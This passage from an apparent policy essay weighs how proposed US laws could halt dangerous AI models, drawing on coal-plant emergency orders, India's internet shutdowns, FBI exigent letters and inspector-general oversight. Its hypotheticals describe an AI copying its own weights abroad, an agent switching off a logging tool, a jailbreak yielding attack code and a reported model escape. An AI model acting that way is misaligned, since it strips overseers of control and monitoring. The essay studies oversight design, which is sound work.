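Wright's wording changed little at first. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) quotes his first finding of an emergency "in portions of the Midwest region". The finding in his second order, given in the department's rehearing order of the same title (2026), is almost identical. Later he added evidence from the plant's operation. The American Public Power Association reported the department's claim that Campbell had produced over 650 megawatts every day before and during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026.

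The sixth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, gives the government's case. MISO declared emergency alerts during the storm and said its supply was still at risk. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid rated the region at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years. New plants in MISO's fast-track program are at least three years away, and a coal plant is hard to restart once its workers have left and dismantling has begun. Wright therefore concluded that the plant had to run continuously for as long as he found a shortage likely to persist.

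These are reasonable arguments for keeping an old power plant, but they describe a long-term planning problem. Wright wrote that the emergency conditions were likely to continue "in subsequent years". The plant's output, which he also cites, is weak evidence that the plant was needed. Campbell generated about 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026, an average of 395 megawatts, or 28 percent of its capacity. This shows that MISO used the plant, but not that there would have been blackouts without it. A Commerce Secretary could similarly treat every month without an incident as proof that a halt was working.

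Other orders under the same law do end. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists many that grid operators requested, such as one for the mid-Atlantic operator PJM that lasted from 13 to 16 October. Once demand falls, neither the operator nor the department has much reason to continue. The coal orders serve the administration's open and lasting policy of supporting the coal industry. Wright has repeatedly renewed orders for plants in Colorado, Indiana and Washington State as well.

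### Who fought the Campbell orders

Consumers Energy had little reason to resist, because it expected to recover its costs from electricity customers. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. In May its lawyer put the net cost at $43 million, Inside Climate News reported. The first figure is probably higher partly because it is more recent and partly because the net cost subtracts revenue from the plant's electricity sales. An AI developer under a halt order could not pass its costs on to anyone else, so it would fight much harder, and an AI halt would probably face pressure to end sooner.

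But Campbell had determined opponents too. By August 2026, Michigan's attorney general had asked the department five times to reconsider its orders and had filed four petitions in the D.C. Circuit, according to News From The States. At the argument in May, the government's lawyer said the Secretary had "sole discretion" to decide how much risk of a shortage was too much (The Regulatory Review, *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, 2026).

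On 11 September, three D.C. Circuit judges rejected that reading in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). They held that the power covers only a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department in particular. The government had previously used it for short-term crises, they noted, "not as a substitute for the states' long-term reliability planning". They also warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions", as Howland (2026) reports in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

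The ruling came 476 days after the first order, when the sixth was already in force. Two months later Wright signed the seventh. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) describes this as defying the court, although the judges had set aside only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. Still, their reasoning casts serious doubt on the later ones. The department has asked the full court to rehear the case, and a coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the request, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. In mid-November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. If the seventh order runs its full term, the plant will have spent 630 days under 90-day orders.

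The FRONTIER Act improves on section 202(c) by requiring the Secretary to state the criteria for lifting an order. In his sixth order, Wright did not say what would have to change before Campbell could close. But both laws let one official decide whether to renew, and the Campbell orders suggest that an official with a long-term aim can keep writing new findings.

### Making Congress vote

Requiring Congress to approve each extension would give the decision to Congress rather than the president. Goitein proposed in her 2024 testimony that every national emergency end after 30 days unless Congress approves it, and that any renewal also need Congress's approval. Several bills would do this. The best known is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced in 2019 after the fight over the border wall. Committees in both houses approved versions of the reform in 2024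 with bipartisan support, but Congress has not enacted it.

Lee's bill exempted emergencies that presidents use only for sanctions under IEEPA, which make up most of the long-running ones. Goitein would require congressional approval for these too, but would let Congress vote on them as a package. Halt orders should be rare enough for Congress to consider each one separately.

Thirty days is probably too soon for Congress to vote on a halt, because the hearing under the FRONTIER Act might not end until day 40. Members wouldn't yet know how well the Secretary's evidence had held up. Congress could instead let the provisional order and the first final order run their course, up to 135 days in total, and then require its approval every year, so a three-year halt would need three votes.

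A legislature may also approve extensions too readily, as Egypt's did for decades. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to prevent this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a response to the September 11 attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority in both houses could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would require 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent after that.

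Under Ackerman's plan, Congress would have to vote about 18 times to sustain a three-year halt, and 15 of those votes would require an 80 percent majority. If every member voted, 21 senators or 88 representatives could end it. An emergency would continue only while most of the opposition agreed that it was real, so the plan would strongly protect against a president using a halt to punish a critic. But 21 senators could also end a justified halt, either by mistake or because they represented the states where the halted developer employs the most people.

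Congress probably could not bind itself to such a rule. A later Congress could extend the halt by passing an ordinary law with a simple majority and the president's signature, though the Senate would usually need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. By the fourth extension, passing an ordinary law would be easier than following the rule.

### When a needed halt lapses

Congress sometimes lets a law expire even when almost everyone wants to keep it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend security rules for high-risk chemical plants. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, the summer recess began, and the rules lapsed. A halt on a model that was still dangerous could lapse the same way. The developer would lobby hard for a lapse, much of the evidence might be secret, and a few days online could be enough for someone to steal the model or for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

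This objection is serious because ending a necessary halt could do far more damage than prolonging an unnecessary one. But it applies mainly to a law that lets congressional leaders decide the timing. A halt statute could guarantee a vote in both houses before the deadline, with limited debate and no filibuster. It could also allow one short extension if an attack or disaster kept Congress from meeting. House leaders declared in 2025 that days no longer counted, but doing so again would not prolong a halt, because a House rule cannot postpone an expiry date set by statute.

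A guaranteed vote would not help if a majority made a mistake. The Secretary could still issue a new order on new facts, and many developers would hesitate to restart a model that the government had just called catastrophic. Congress would also need to keep the exclusivity clause. After the main export-control law lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers under another statute to keep the controls in place. A Secretary who lost a vote on a halt might also look for another statute to use.

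If Congress voted on a named developer, the developer's rivals would lobby for an extension, and the developer might argue that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument from the software company Kaspersky in 2018 and from TikTok in 2024, partly because it saw the laws as protecting security. Congress would find an extension harder to defend if its members had spent the debate attacking the developer's politics.

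### A halt meant to last for years

Some advocates, such as supporters of the "Off Switch" agenda, want a halt that could last for decades, which an effective expiry rule would obstruct. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 20-year halt would need 81 findings that the risk was "present or impending" for each developer it covered. Someone who believed in the moratorium would probably sign them all. But after the first few years, "imminent" would mean little more than "emergency" did in Wright's later orders, and a future Secretary could use the same loose meaning against a company she disliked.

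A lasting halt should therefore require an ordinary law. Goitein compares standby powers to an advance medical directive, a best guess about what a president might need when a crisis moves too fast for Congress. After several months Congress has had time to act, so that reason for leaving the decision to one official no longer applies. An ordinary law could also cover every developer doing the same kind of work, pay for inspectors, make exceptions for medical research and set conditions for restarting. An emergency order against one company's model can do little of this.

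Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the legislative route in September 2026 with a bill. Its supporters must persuade both houses and then either win over the president or override his veto. People who expect AI to cause human extinction may find that hurdle too high, but a moratorium that could not win those votes would be fragile. It would depend on one Secretary's signature every 90 days, and the next president could appoint someone who refused to sign.

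Congress can move quickly when enough members agree. The law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban took 50 days from introduction to signature in 2024, although members had been arguing about TikTok for years. An emergency order lasting 135 days would leave time for a similar bill. A broad moratorium would be much harder to draft, so its supporters would do well to have a text ready before any emergency. They should also give it a review date, because an ordinary law can outlive its purpose too, and repealing it would take both houses and the president.

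## Do narrow triggers and published reasons prevent misuse?

An expiry date limits how long a bad halt order lasts. Congress could also try to prevent bad orders by narrowing the circumstances in which the Secretary can issue one and by requiring her to publish her reasons. The two House bills describe those circumstances very differently, and neither would require her to publish her reasons when a halt begins.

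### Two ways to write a trigger

Two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives have different triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a past incident, though it usually need not have caused harm. The FRONTIER Act requires only a "present or impending" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

The FRONTIER Act's seemingly strict numerical thresholds cover the size of the feared disaster, not its likelihood. The bill requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so one Secretary might act on a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and another on a 1 in 10,000 chance. Private evaluators assessing a developer must consider whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, but Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to do the same. She could therefore halt a model that the evaluators thought was worth the risk.

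The thresholds could also exclude some serious dangers. If criminals used a model for 10,000 ransomware attacks costing victims $500,000 each, losses would total $5 billion, but the Secretary would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident. A day-long failure of a payment network might cost shops billions in lost sales while damaging very little property. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supports the bill but points out that better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computation. He would let the threshold move in both directions and also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

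The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite fault, because its wording covers events that few people would call emergencies. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction is a covered incident no matter who interferes, so an employee who delays a routine shutdown to finish an experiment has arguably caused one. The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context. A hostile official might apply this to a model that refuses a military customer's instruction because its developer trained it to refuse. The developer would reply that the model was pursuing the intended goal, but the bill doesn't settle whose intention matters when developer and operator disagree. It exempts trivial violations that developers correct within 30 days, but has no similar exception for trivial incidents.

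### A model that copies itself

Suppose a model doing routine research at a large developer copies its weights to a rented server abroad, and nobody knows what the copy is doing.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably allow an order, because the model gained access to its own weights without permission. But the bill covers only companies that make a covered technology available to others and earn money from it. If a court applied that test to each model separately, a model that the developer had never released would fall outside the bill. The order would also come after the copy had left, so shutting down the developer's servers would prevent further copies but would not stop the one abroad.

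The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes three kinds of conduct, one of which is a model evading its developer's control. But the Secretary would also need reason to expect a disaster of the required size. She could probably make that case quickly for a model that was very good at hacking. For a weaker model, she might have little evidence beyond the escape itself.

The developer would have to report the escape within 72 hours either way, because loss of control is a "critical safety incident". According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the Canary Institute's blog, this duty covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if it does no harm. That would include the escape behind the Hugging Face break-in, which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) attributes to a pre-release model called GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Kill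 Switch Act's exemption for testing would probably exclude the same escape.

But the commentary also notes that the Under Secretary would have no duty to pass these reports on to the Secretary, and that the bill grants no power to demand documents. Only the private evaluators, who would cover roughly five companies, would have to alert the Secretary. The AI Kill Switch Act does give its Secretary subpoena power. So officials would receive more warnings under the FRONTIER Act, but they might struggle to find out whether one justified an order.

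The best time to act would have been before the escape, perhaps when the developer's tests showed that the model would escape if it could. The AI Kill Switch Act would not allow an order then, because behavior in structured testing doesn't count. The FRONTIER Act would allow one if the Secretary judged the danger "impending". That word is vague enough to worry anyone who distrusts the Secretary, but a stricter one might make her wait until the model had escaped.

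### A disputed report about safeguards

Suppose a company reports that a few simple prompts get past a popular model's safeguards and make it write code for attacking power stations. The model's developer says the code is useless and that other models write it too.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not allow an order based on the report alone, because researchers found the weakness by testing. Once a criminal had exploited the weakness, the Secretary could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Her case would be much stronger once the attacks had caused $100 million in damage, but an order would then come too late to prevent that damage.

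Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order almost at once, without a technical assessment. If the report turned out to be wrong, the developer might have lost 45 days of business. The developer's best argument would be the comparison with other models, which Anthropic also relied on in June. But the Secretary could conclude that rivals' models don't count. Although the relevant part of the bill's definition concerns help that is "not publicly available", the exception for information that people can find elsewhere applies only if they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model".

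Under this wording, if five models were equally dangerous, the Secretary could halt one and leave the other four alone. The drafters may have wanted to stop developers from using each other's dangerous models as an excuse, which is a reasonable aim.

### A small fault at an unpopular company

In a third hypothetical case, an AI developer has just annoyed the president. Its agent, which handles a utility's billing, switches off a logging tool because the tool slows it down.

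This is a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act because the agent subverted a monitoring mechanism. The order would have to be proportionate, so a judge would probably reject a complete shutdown. But the judge might uphold a two-week suspension of the developer's agents, and the developer could lose several large customers as a result.

To issue a final order under the FRONTIER Act over a logging fault in a billing program, the Secretary would have to sign a finding that the fault pointed to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and most officials would be too embarrassed to do that. A provisional order is easier, since she would need only a preliminary determination, would not have to publish it and would rarely face a judge before the final order. The definition excludes such a fault, but for up to 45 days a lot would depend on whether the Secretary chose to respect it.

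Faults like this may be common. Rep. Lieu said in August, according to his office, that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization, and lesser misbehavior is presumably much more frequent. If five developers each had 200 covered incidents a year, a Secretary could meet the trigger by acting on any one of the 1,000, and no one could tell from that why she chose that company.

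### The price of acting early

If officials can halt a model only after it has caused damage, they avoid false alarms but cannot prevent the first disaster. Suppose they instead act on reports about safeguards, and receive 20 alarming ones, of which one is right. Acting on every report means halting 20 models to prevent one disaster. If each halt lasts 45 days and stops a model that earns $10 billion a year, the developers together lose about $25 billion in revenue. If each halt lasts seven days, while evaluators check the report, the loss is about $3.8 billion.

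Congress could therefore accept weak evidence for a short or partial halt and demand much stronger evidence for a long one. A disputed report might justify blocking a model's cybersecurity functions for a week, while a harmless incident might justify only preserving records and pausing the part of the system that misbehaved. The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions like these but does not require the Secretary to try one first.

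No wording will fully restrain a determined official. The Energy Department treated a long-term shortage of power plants as an emergency for more than a year before a court rejected its reading of the law. According to Harvard EELP, the administration also used the national energy emergency to speed up environmental reviews of extractive energy projects, a sharp departure from past practice. A numerical threshold such as 50 casualties is harder to stretch than the word "emergency", but only if people outside the department can see how the Secretary applied it.

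### What published reasons can do

A Secretary who publishes her reasons commits herself to one account of why she acted. After the June order against Anthropic, officials gave several reasons over a few weeks. If the Commerce Department had published a full explanation with its letter, everyone could have seen which reasons came later. US courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so a better reason its lawyers think of afterwards is of limited use.

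A developer and a judge could hold the Secretary to a written finding even if it stayed secret, but publication lets other people check it. Suppose she reports that a model gave dangerous help in 3 of 100 attempts on a named test. University researchers can repeat the test and run it on a rival developer's model. If that model gives dangerous help in 5 of 100 attempts, she will have to explain why she did not halt it. There will probably never be enough halt orders for a statistical study like the one on tariff exemptions, but even two similar cases with different outcomes would be worth asking about.

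Comparisons work best when the test predates the dispute, because the Secretary then can't design it around one company. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to apply any published methods helps, and the Secretary would have to tell Congress twice a year about any changes to them. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which already develops such methods, though he would leave enforcement to other officials.

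A published reason can be accurate and still be a pretext. A Secretary more careful than the Pentagon's officials would publish a correct description of a real flaw. Readers could then learn about her motive only if a rival's model had the same flaw and they could compare how she treated the two.

Publishing reasons can also do harm. A Secretary who has told the country that a model could kill thousands of people will find it awkward to lift the order a month later, so the duty to publish might prolong some halts. The announcement would also damage the developer's reputation, even if the department later admitted a mistake. Publishing the developer's reply alongside the order would slightly reduce both problems.

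### What the FRONTIER Act would keep from the public

The FRONTIER Act requires final orders, renewals and rescissions to be published, but not provisional orders, so the public might wait 45 days for the first official explanation. The wait could be longer, because the bill sets no deadline for publishing a final order.

Some halts might never produce a public document. The Secretary would have to publish a decision to rescind a provisional order on day 30, but if she let the order lapse on day 45, she would only have to notify four congressional committees. An official using the power to frighten a company would therefore have a reason to wait for the order to lapse.

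The Secretary's written refusals to lift an order would also stay unpublished. They might be the best evidence that an order was no longer needed, since they would show what the developer had fixed and why the Secretary still objected.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, users would probably hear about a halt quickly from the developer, but the Secretary would never have to publish her reasons.

Even when the Secretary published under the FRONTIER Act, she could black out trade secrets and security details. These exceptions are sensible, since such details could help people get past a model's safeguards. But a finding about a dangerous AI model consists largely of such details. If she removed the test, the number of failures, the broken safeguard and the type of attack, readers might learn only that a named model presents an imminent catastrophic risk for reasons of national security. She could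 also give the same brief justification for most of her redactions.

Congress could bar her from removing certain facts, such as how the model compared with its rivals, whether anyone outside the department had confirmed the result, and which companies had supplied evidence. These facts would rarely help an attacker. She could publish most of the rest once the developer had fixed the flaw.

### India's internet shutdowns

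India's internet shutdowns show how a duty to publish emergency orders can work in practice. In August 2019 the government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir as it revoked the region's autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, challenged the shutdown in court. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that officials could suspend the internet only when necessary and unavoidable, after considering less intrusive measures, and could not do so indefinitely.

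The rules at the time did not require officials to publish their orders, so the Court read that duty into them. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, quotes the judges' reasoning that people must be able to see an order affecting "lives, liberty and property". A committee of senior officials also had to review each order within days and then every week. The ruling did not end the restrictions in Kashmir, where 4G mobile internet stayed off until February 2021.

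Shutdowns elsewhere continued too. Human Rights Watch's *India Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023), which presents research carried out with the Internet Freedom Foundation, counted 127 in the three years after the ruling, across 18 of India's 28 states. They had these grounds:

| Ground | Shutdowns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or responding to protests | 54 | 43% |
| Preventing cheating in exams | 37 | 29% |
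| Communal violence | 18 | 14% |
| Other law and order concerns | 18 | 14% |

These figures leave out Jammu and Kashmir, which had far more shutdowns than anywhere else. Scroll.in cites a count of 106 shutdowns across India in 2021, 85 of them in Jammu and Kashmir. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) gives a total of 428 between 2020 and 2024.

Eleven of the 18 states did not publish their orders, and Human Rights Watch found that many of the published orders failed to justify the supposed risk to public safety. The Internet Freedom Foundation had asked state governments for their records 11 months after the ruling, and its *RTI responses from Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat show compliance failure* reports that Gujarat had exempted part of its Home Department from the freedom-of-information law. Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is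 Ignored In India* analysed six states and concluded that officials were ignoring the Court's orders or using legal technicalities to get around them.

The exam shutdowns are a good example of officials stretching a trigger. The law allowed suspensions for a public emergency or public safety, and cheating in an exam is neither a public emergency nor a threat to public safety. But officials often said openly that they were trying to prevent cheating. Publishing a reason deters an official only if it would embarrass her or lose her a lawsuit, and some politicians probably expected parents to approve.

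The duty to publish worked in West Bengal, but late. The state suspended internet access in 2022 to prevent cheating. Maheshwari and Daka report that the government published the order and the review committee's findings only after somebody sued. The High Court read them and suspended the shutdown as disproportionate. Without a lawsuit, a citizen could file an information request, but officials have up to 30 days to answer. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* found that about 71 percent of the 916 shutdowns it recorded worldwide lasted a day or less, so most would be over before the answer came.

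In November 2024 India's central government wrote the publication duty into formal rules and limited each shutdown to 15 days. *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act*, a review of orders from 2025 and 2026 by the digital rights group SFLC.in, found that officials still sent most orders only to government departments and telecom companies. Orders in Assam ran "until further orders", several states cited the old rules, and a police superintendent in Bihar cited no law. Many orders relied on stock phrases about public peace. The new rules have no meaningful penalty for an official who fails to publish.

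Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026) counted 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, fewer than in previous years. Published reasons probably don't explain much of the fall, because most orders stayed unpublished. India's record shows that officials can disobey a duty to publish for years. It doesn't prove that the duty had no effect, because nobody knows how many shutdowns India would have had without the 2020 ruling.

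An American Secretary would probably comply more often. She would issue only a few orders, each closely covered by the press, while dozens of Indian officials issue hundreds. A halted developer would receive its order directly and could afford to challenge it, unlike a laborer in Rajasthan who loses a day's wages because the attendance system is offline. But the FRONTIER Act, like the Indian rules, has no penalty for failing to publish and leaves early review of an order to the government that issued it.

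Congress could fix the first of these by making every halt order, including a provisional one, lapse on day 14 unless the Secretary had published her reasons. This would not delay an urgent halt, and anyone could check whether she had met the deadline.

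## What inspectors general and public inquiries can do

Outsiders can test only the reasons that a Secretary publishes. An inspector general, a watchdog inside a department who reports to both its head and Congress, can also read the passages the Secretary blacked out and officials' emails about the decision. Both departments that would issue halt orders have an inspector general, but neither of the July 2026 bills gives inspectors general a role in reviewing the orders.

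### Powers and limits

Inspectors general have direct access to their department's records, can subpoena documents and can question people under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They hire their own staff, and employees can bring them complaints in confidence. When they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they must immediately tell the department's head, who must send their report to Congress unaltered within seven days.

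These investigative powers would help expose a pretext. Judge Lin had to infer the Pentagon's motive largely from one memo, a few emails and officials' public statements. An inspector general could read the early drafts of a finding and check whether officials had decided to halt a model before anyone tested it.

An inspector general cannot suspend or cancel an order, so a Secretary who receives a damning report can still leave the model offline. This limit makes sense because Congress wanted to separate auditing from management, and an auditor who could lift a halt would share responsibility for whatever happened next.

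Most inspectors general also cover only their own department. The reported conversations behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic involved the Treasury and the White House as well as Commerce. Commerce's inspector general could search Commerce's files for evidence of those conversations but could not demand records from the White House.

Some department heads can block an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds. The Secretary of Homeland Security can do this, though Congress must be told each time. The Secretary of Commerce lacks this power, which is a small point in favor of the FRONTIER Act.

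Inspectors general could investigate a halt order under existing law, but nothing would require them to start, or to finish while the order was still in force.

### The FBI's "exigent letters"

The best evidence that an inspector general can expose false emergencies comes from an investigation of the FBI. After the attacks of September 11, FBI agents in New York began sending phone companies "exigent letters" to get telephone records quickly. The letters cited urgent circumstances and promised that a subpoena would follow. The practice spread to a counterterrorism unit at headquarters. Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, investigated it and reported in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) that the unit sent at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006, asking about more than 2,000 telephone numbers.

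Many of the letters did not involve an emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the subpoena the letter mentioned. Fine did not say exactly how many of the claimed emergencies were false, and he probably couldn't, because agents had not recorded why they needed the records. Some letters did concern very serious terrorist threats, and the FBI was dealing with hundreds of threats a year.

Fine's account describes careless habits more than a plot. Agents told him they had inherited the practice or thought somebody else had approved the letters. Three phone companies had employees in the unit's office, some of whom drafted letters for agents to sign. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". A department that borrowed engineers from AI developers to advise on halts could develop similar habits.

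The FBI's own lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop them. Fine's office began asking questions in 2006, after Congress ordered it to audit a related power, the national security letter. The office first reported the practice in March 2007, four years after the unit's first letter. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) gave a full account almost three years later.

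Soon after Fine's staff started asking questions, FBI officials began issuing "blanket" letters, 11 in all, to justify earlier requests retroactively, which the law did not allow. The 2007 report had more effect. The FBI stopped using exigent letters, trained its agents, moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices and deleted records for nearly 20 percent of the telephone numbers involved.

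After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI argued for the first time that it could have obtained some of the records without a subpoena or an emergency. Justice Department lawyers partly agreed. But Fine pointed out that nobody had relied on this theory when the FBI requested the records.

Unlike a halt order, informal pressure on developers could stay hidden for four years. Fine found that, besides sending the letters, agents had asked about at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by telephone, in person and on Post-it notes. An inspector general could look for similar requests to AI companies, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6.

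### What a mandatory review would contain

Fine's office found the exigent letters during an audit that Congress had required. A halt statute should likewise require a review of every order, beginning the day the Secretary signs it.

The review would need to report before the order expires. Under the FRONTIER Act, a short report by day 40 would reach Congress before the provisional order expired. It could establish whether the evidence supported the Secretary's claims about it, who had supplied it, and when officials decided to act. A full report by day 120 would arrive two weeks before the first final order could expire.

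The inspector general's staff would need to see classified evidence, including assessments by agencies outside the department. The statute should require those agencies to hand over their assessments. An experienced fraud investigator may not know whether a jailbreak is serious, so the inspector general should also have money for technical experts from outside the department.

The most valuable part of an inspector general's review would be a comparison with how the department had treated similar companies. Suppose the department received 30 reports of broken safeguards at five developers in a year and halted one model. The published orders would show only the case where the Secretary acted. An inspector general could read the other 29 reports and ask why she didn't act on them.

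Congress should also require a public version, written by the inspector general. The Secretary could ask for deletions but would have to justify them to the committees that receive the full report. Fine's 2010 report shows how much an inspector general can publish about secret work. He kept the details of one type of request classified but disclosed that it appeared in at least 52 exigent letters.

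### The removals of January 2025

A president might dismiss an inspector general who criticizes a halt. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed 17 inspectors general. They learned of it from a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. The White House later called the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and government lawyers argued that the law unconstitutionally limited the president's power to dismiss them.

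That argument has support outside the administration. Goldsmith (2025), a Harvard law professor who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, thought the removals were probably lawful because the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional. He thought the law's limits on who could replace the officials were more important, and that those limits were valid.

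Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that she saw little point in reinstatement, because the president could give Congress the required 30 days' notice and then dismiss them again. The case was still going in July 2026, when she set deadlines for the next stage.

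Both departments that would issue halt orders have had trouble with the office of inspector general. Commerce's last Senate-confirmed inspector general resigned in January 2024 after a scandal. Jill Baisinger, who was filling in, lost her position in the 2025 removals. Government Executive's *2 independent watchdogs quietly replaced by Trump* (2025) reports that Trump then replaced her successor, Roderick Anderson, with Duane Townsend, a career investigator from the same office.

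The leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties had asked President Biden to replace Anderson in 2024, so there was a case for doing so. But in a similar notice about the Education Department's watchdog, Trump said he wanted new leadership to reflect his administration's "changed priorities", although an auditor is supposed to be independent of an administration's priorities. He also described notifying Congress as a "courtesy".

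The Department of Commerce lists Duane Townsend as "Performing the Duties of Inspector General" (*Duane Townsend*). GAO's record of the vacancy, *Inspector General*, shows that a nomination for a permanent inspector general failed. A temporary official who hopes to keep the job has a reason not to embarrass the president who could make him permanent, though nothing suggests that Townsend would go easy on a Commerce Secretary.

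Trump did not remove the Homeland Security inspector general, even though a panel of fellow inspectors general had recommended in 2024 that the president consider removing him for misconduct. The inspector general disputed the panel's findings. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning think tank, contrasts Trump's decision to keep him with the removals of other inspectors general.

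The shortage extends beyond these two departments. CREW is an ethics group critical of Trump, and its *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* also describes a White House decision to withhold the next year's funding from the council that trains inspectors general and investigates complaints against them.

### The Supreme Court's decision on removals

Congress might try to protect inspectors general by allowing a president to dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices struck down a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. They held that the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power on his behalf, and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit removals.

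The ruling did not take any job security from inspectors general, because the law already let the president remove them for any reason if he gave notice. The Court also did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under another official's supervision, from removal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes a later case in which a district judge upheld such protections. An inspector general's lawyers could argue that someone who investigates and reports exercises a different kind of power from a commissioner who enforces the law against companies. That argument might succeed, but Congress shouldn't rely on it when designing a halt law.

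Congress could instead protect the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies work. Congress could therefore bar the Secretary from renewing a halt order until she had received the inspector general's report, sent it to Congress and answered the report's criticisms in writing. A president who fired the inspector general before the report was finished would risk letting the order expire.

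This would not stop him from appointing someone more agreeable. It would also let a slow or hostile inspector general end a justified halt by not finishing the review, so another reviewer should be ready to take over.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could be that reviewer. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. The president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent but could not fire him or her over an embarrassing report, because only Congress has the power of removal.

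The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has relevant experience from its 2020 review of the Commerce Department's tariff exemptions. The FRONTIER Act would already require GAO to report each year on whether private evaluators were independent of AI developers. Requiring it to report on halt orders as well would be a modest extension.

GAO could not lift an order either. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of GAO, may not carry out the laws. GAO is also in a weaker position when an agency refuses to cooperate. It can sue for records, but the president can block a suit over some intelligence files. In 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit over the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

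A watchdog that is independent of the president can still face political pressure. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though Congress did not enact the cut. The last comptroller general's term ended that December, which gave Trump the chance to nominate a successor who could serve into the 2040s.

The two offices could divide the work. The inspector general is already inside the department and could collect documents within days, before anyone lost or rewrote them. GAO could receive copies of all of them and publish its own assessment later, even if the inspector general had left office.

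### Canada's emergency of February 2022

Canada has used both a compulsory inquiry and review by judges to examine the same emergency. In early 2022 truckers and other opponents of COVID-19 rules occupied the center of Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. On 14 February, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that this was the first use of the Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. The government banned some gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Police cleared Ottawa within days, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

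To meet the Act's demanding test, the government needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was a serious threat to Canada's security, which in this case meant a threat of serious violence for political ends, and that no other law could deal with the situation.

Canadian ministers had some strong evidence for invoking the Emergencies Act. Ottawa's police had lost control of the city center, border blockades had disrupted trade, and police in Alberta had just seized weapons near one of the blockades. But police had cleared the busiest crossing the day before ministers invoked the Act, without using its powers. The head of Canada's intelligence service did not think the protests met the definition of a security threat in his agency's law, though he advised Trudeau to use the Act.

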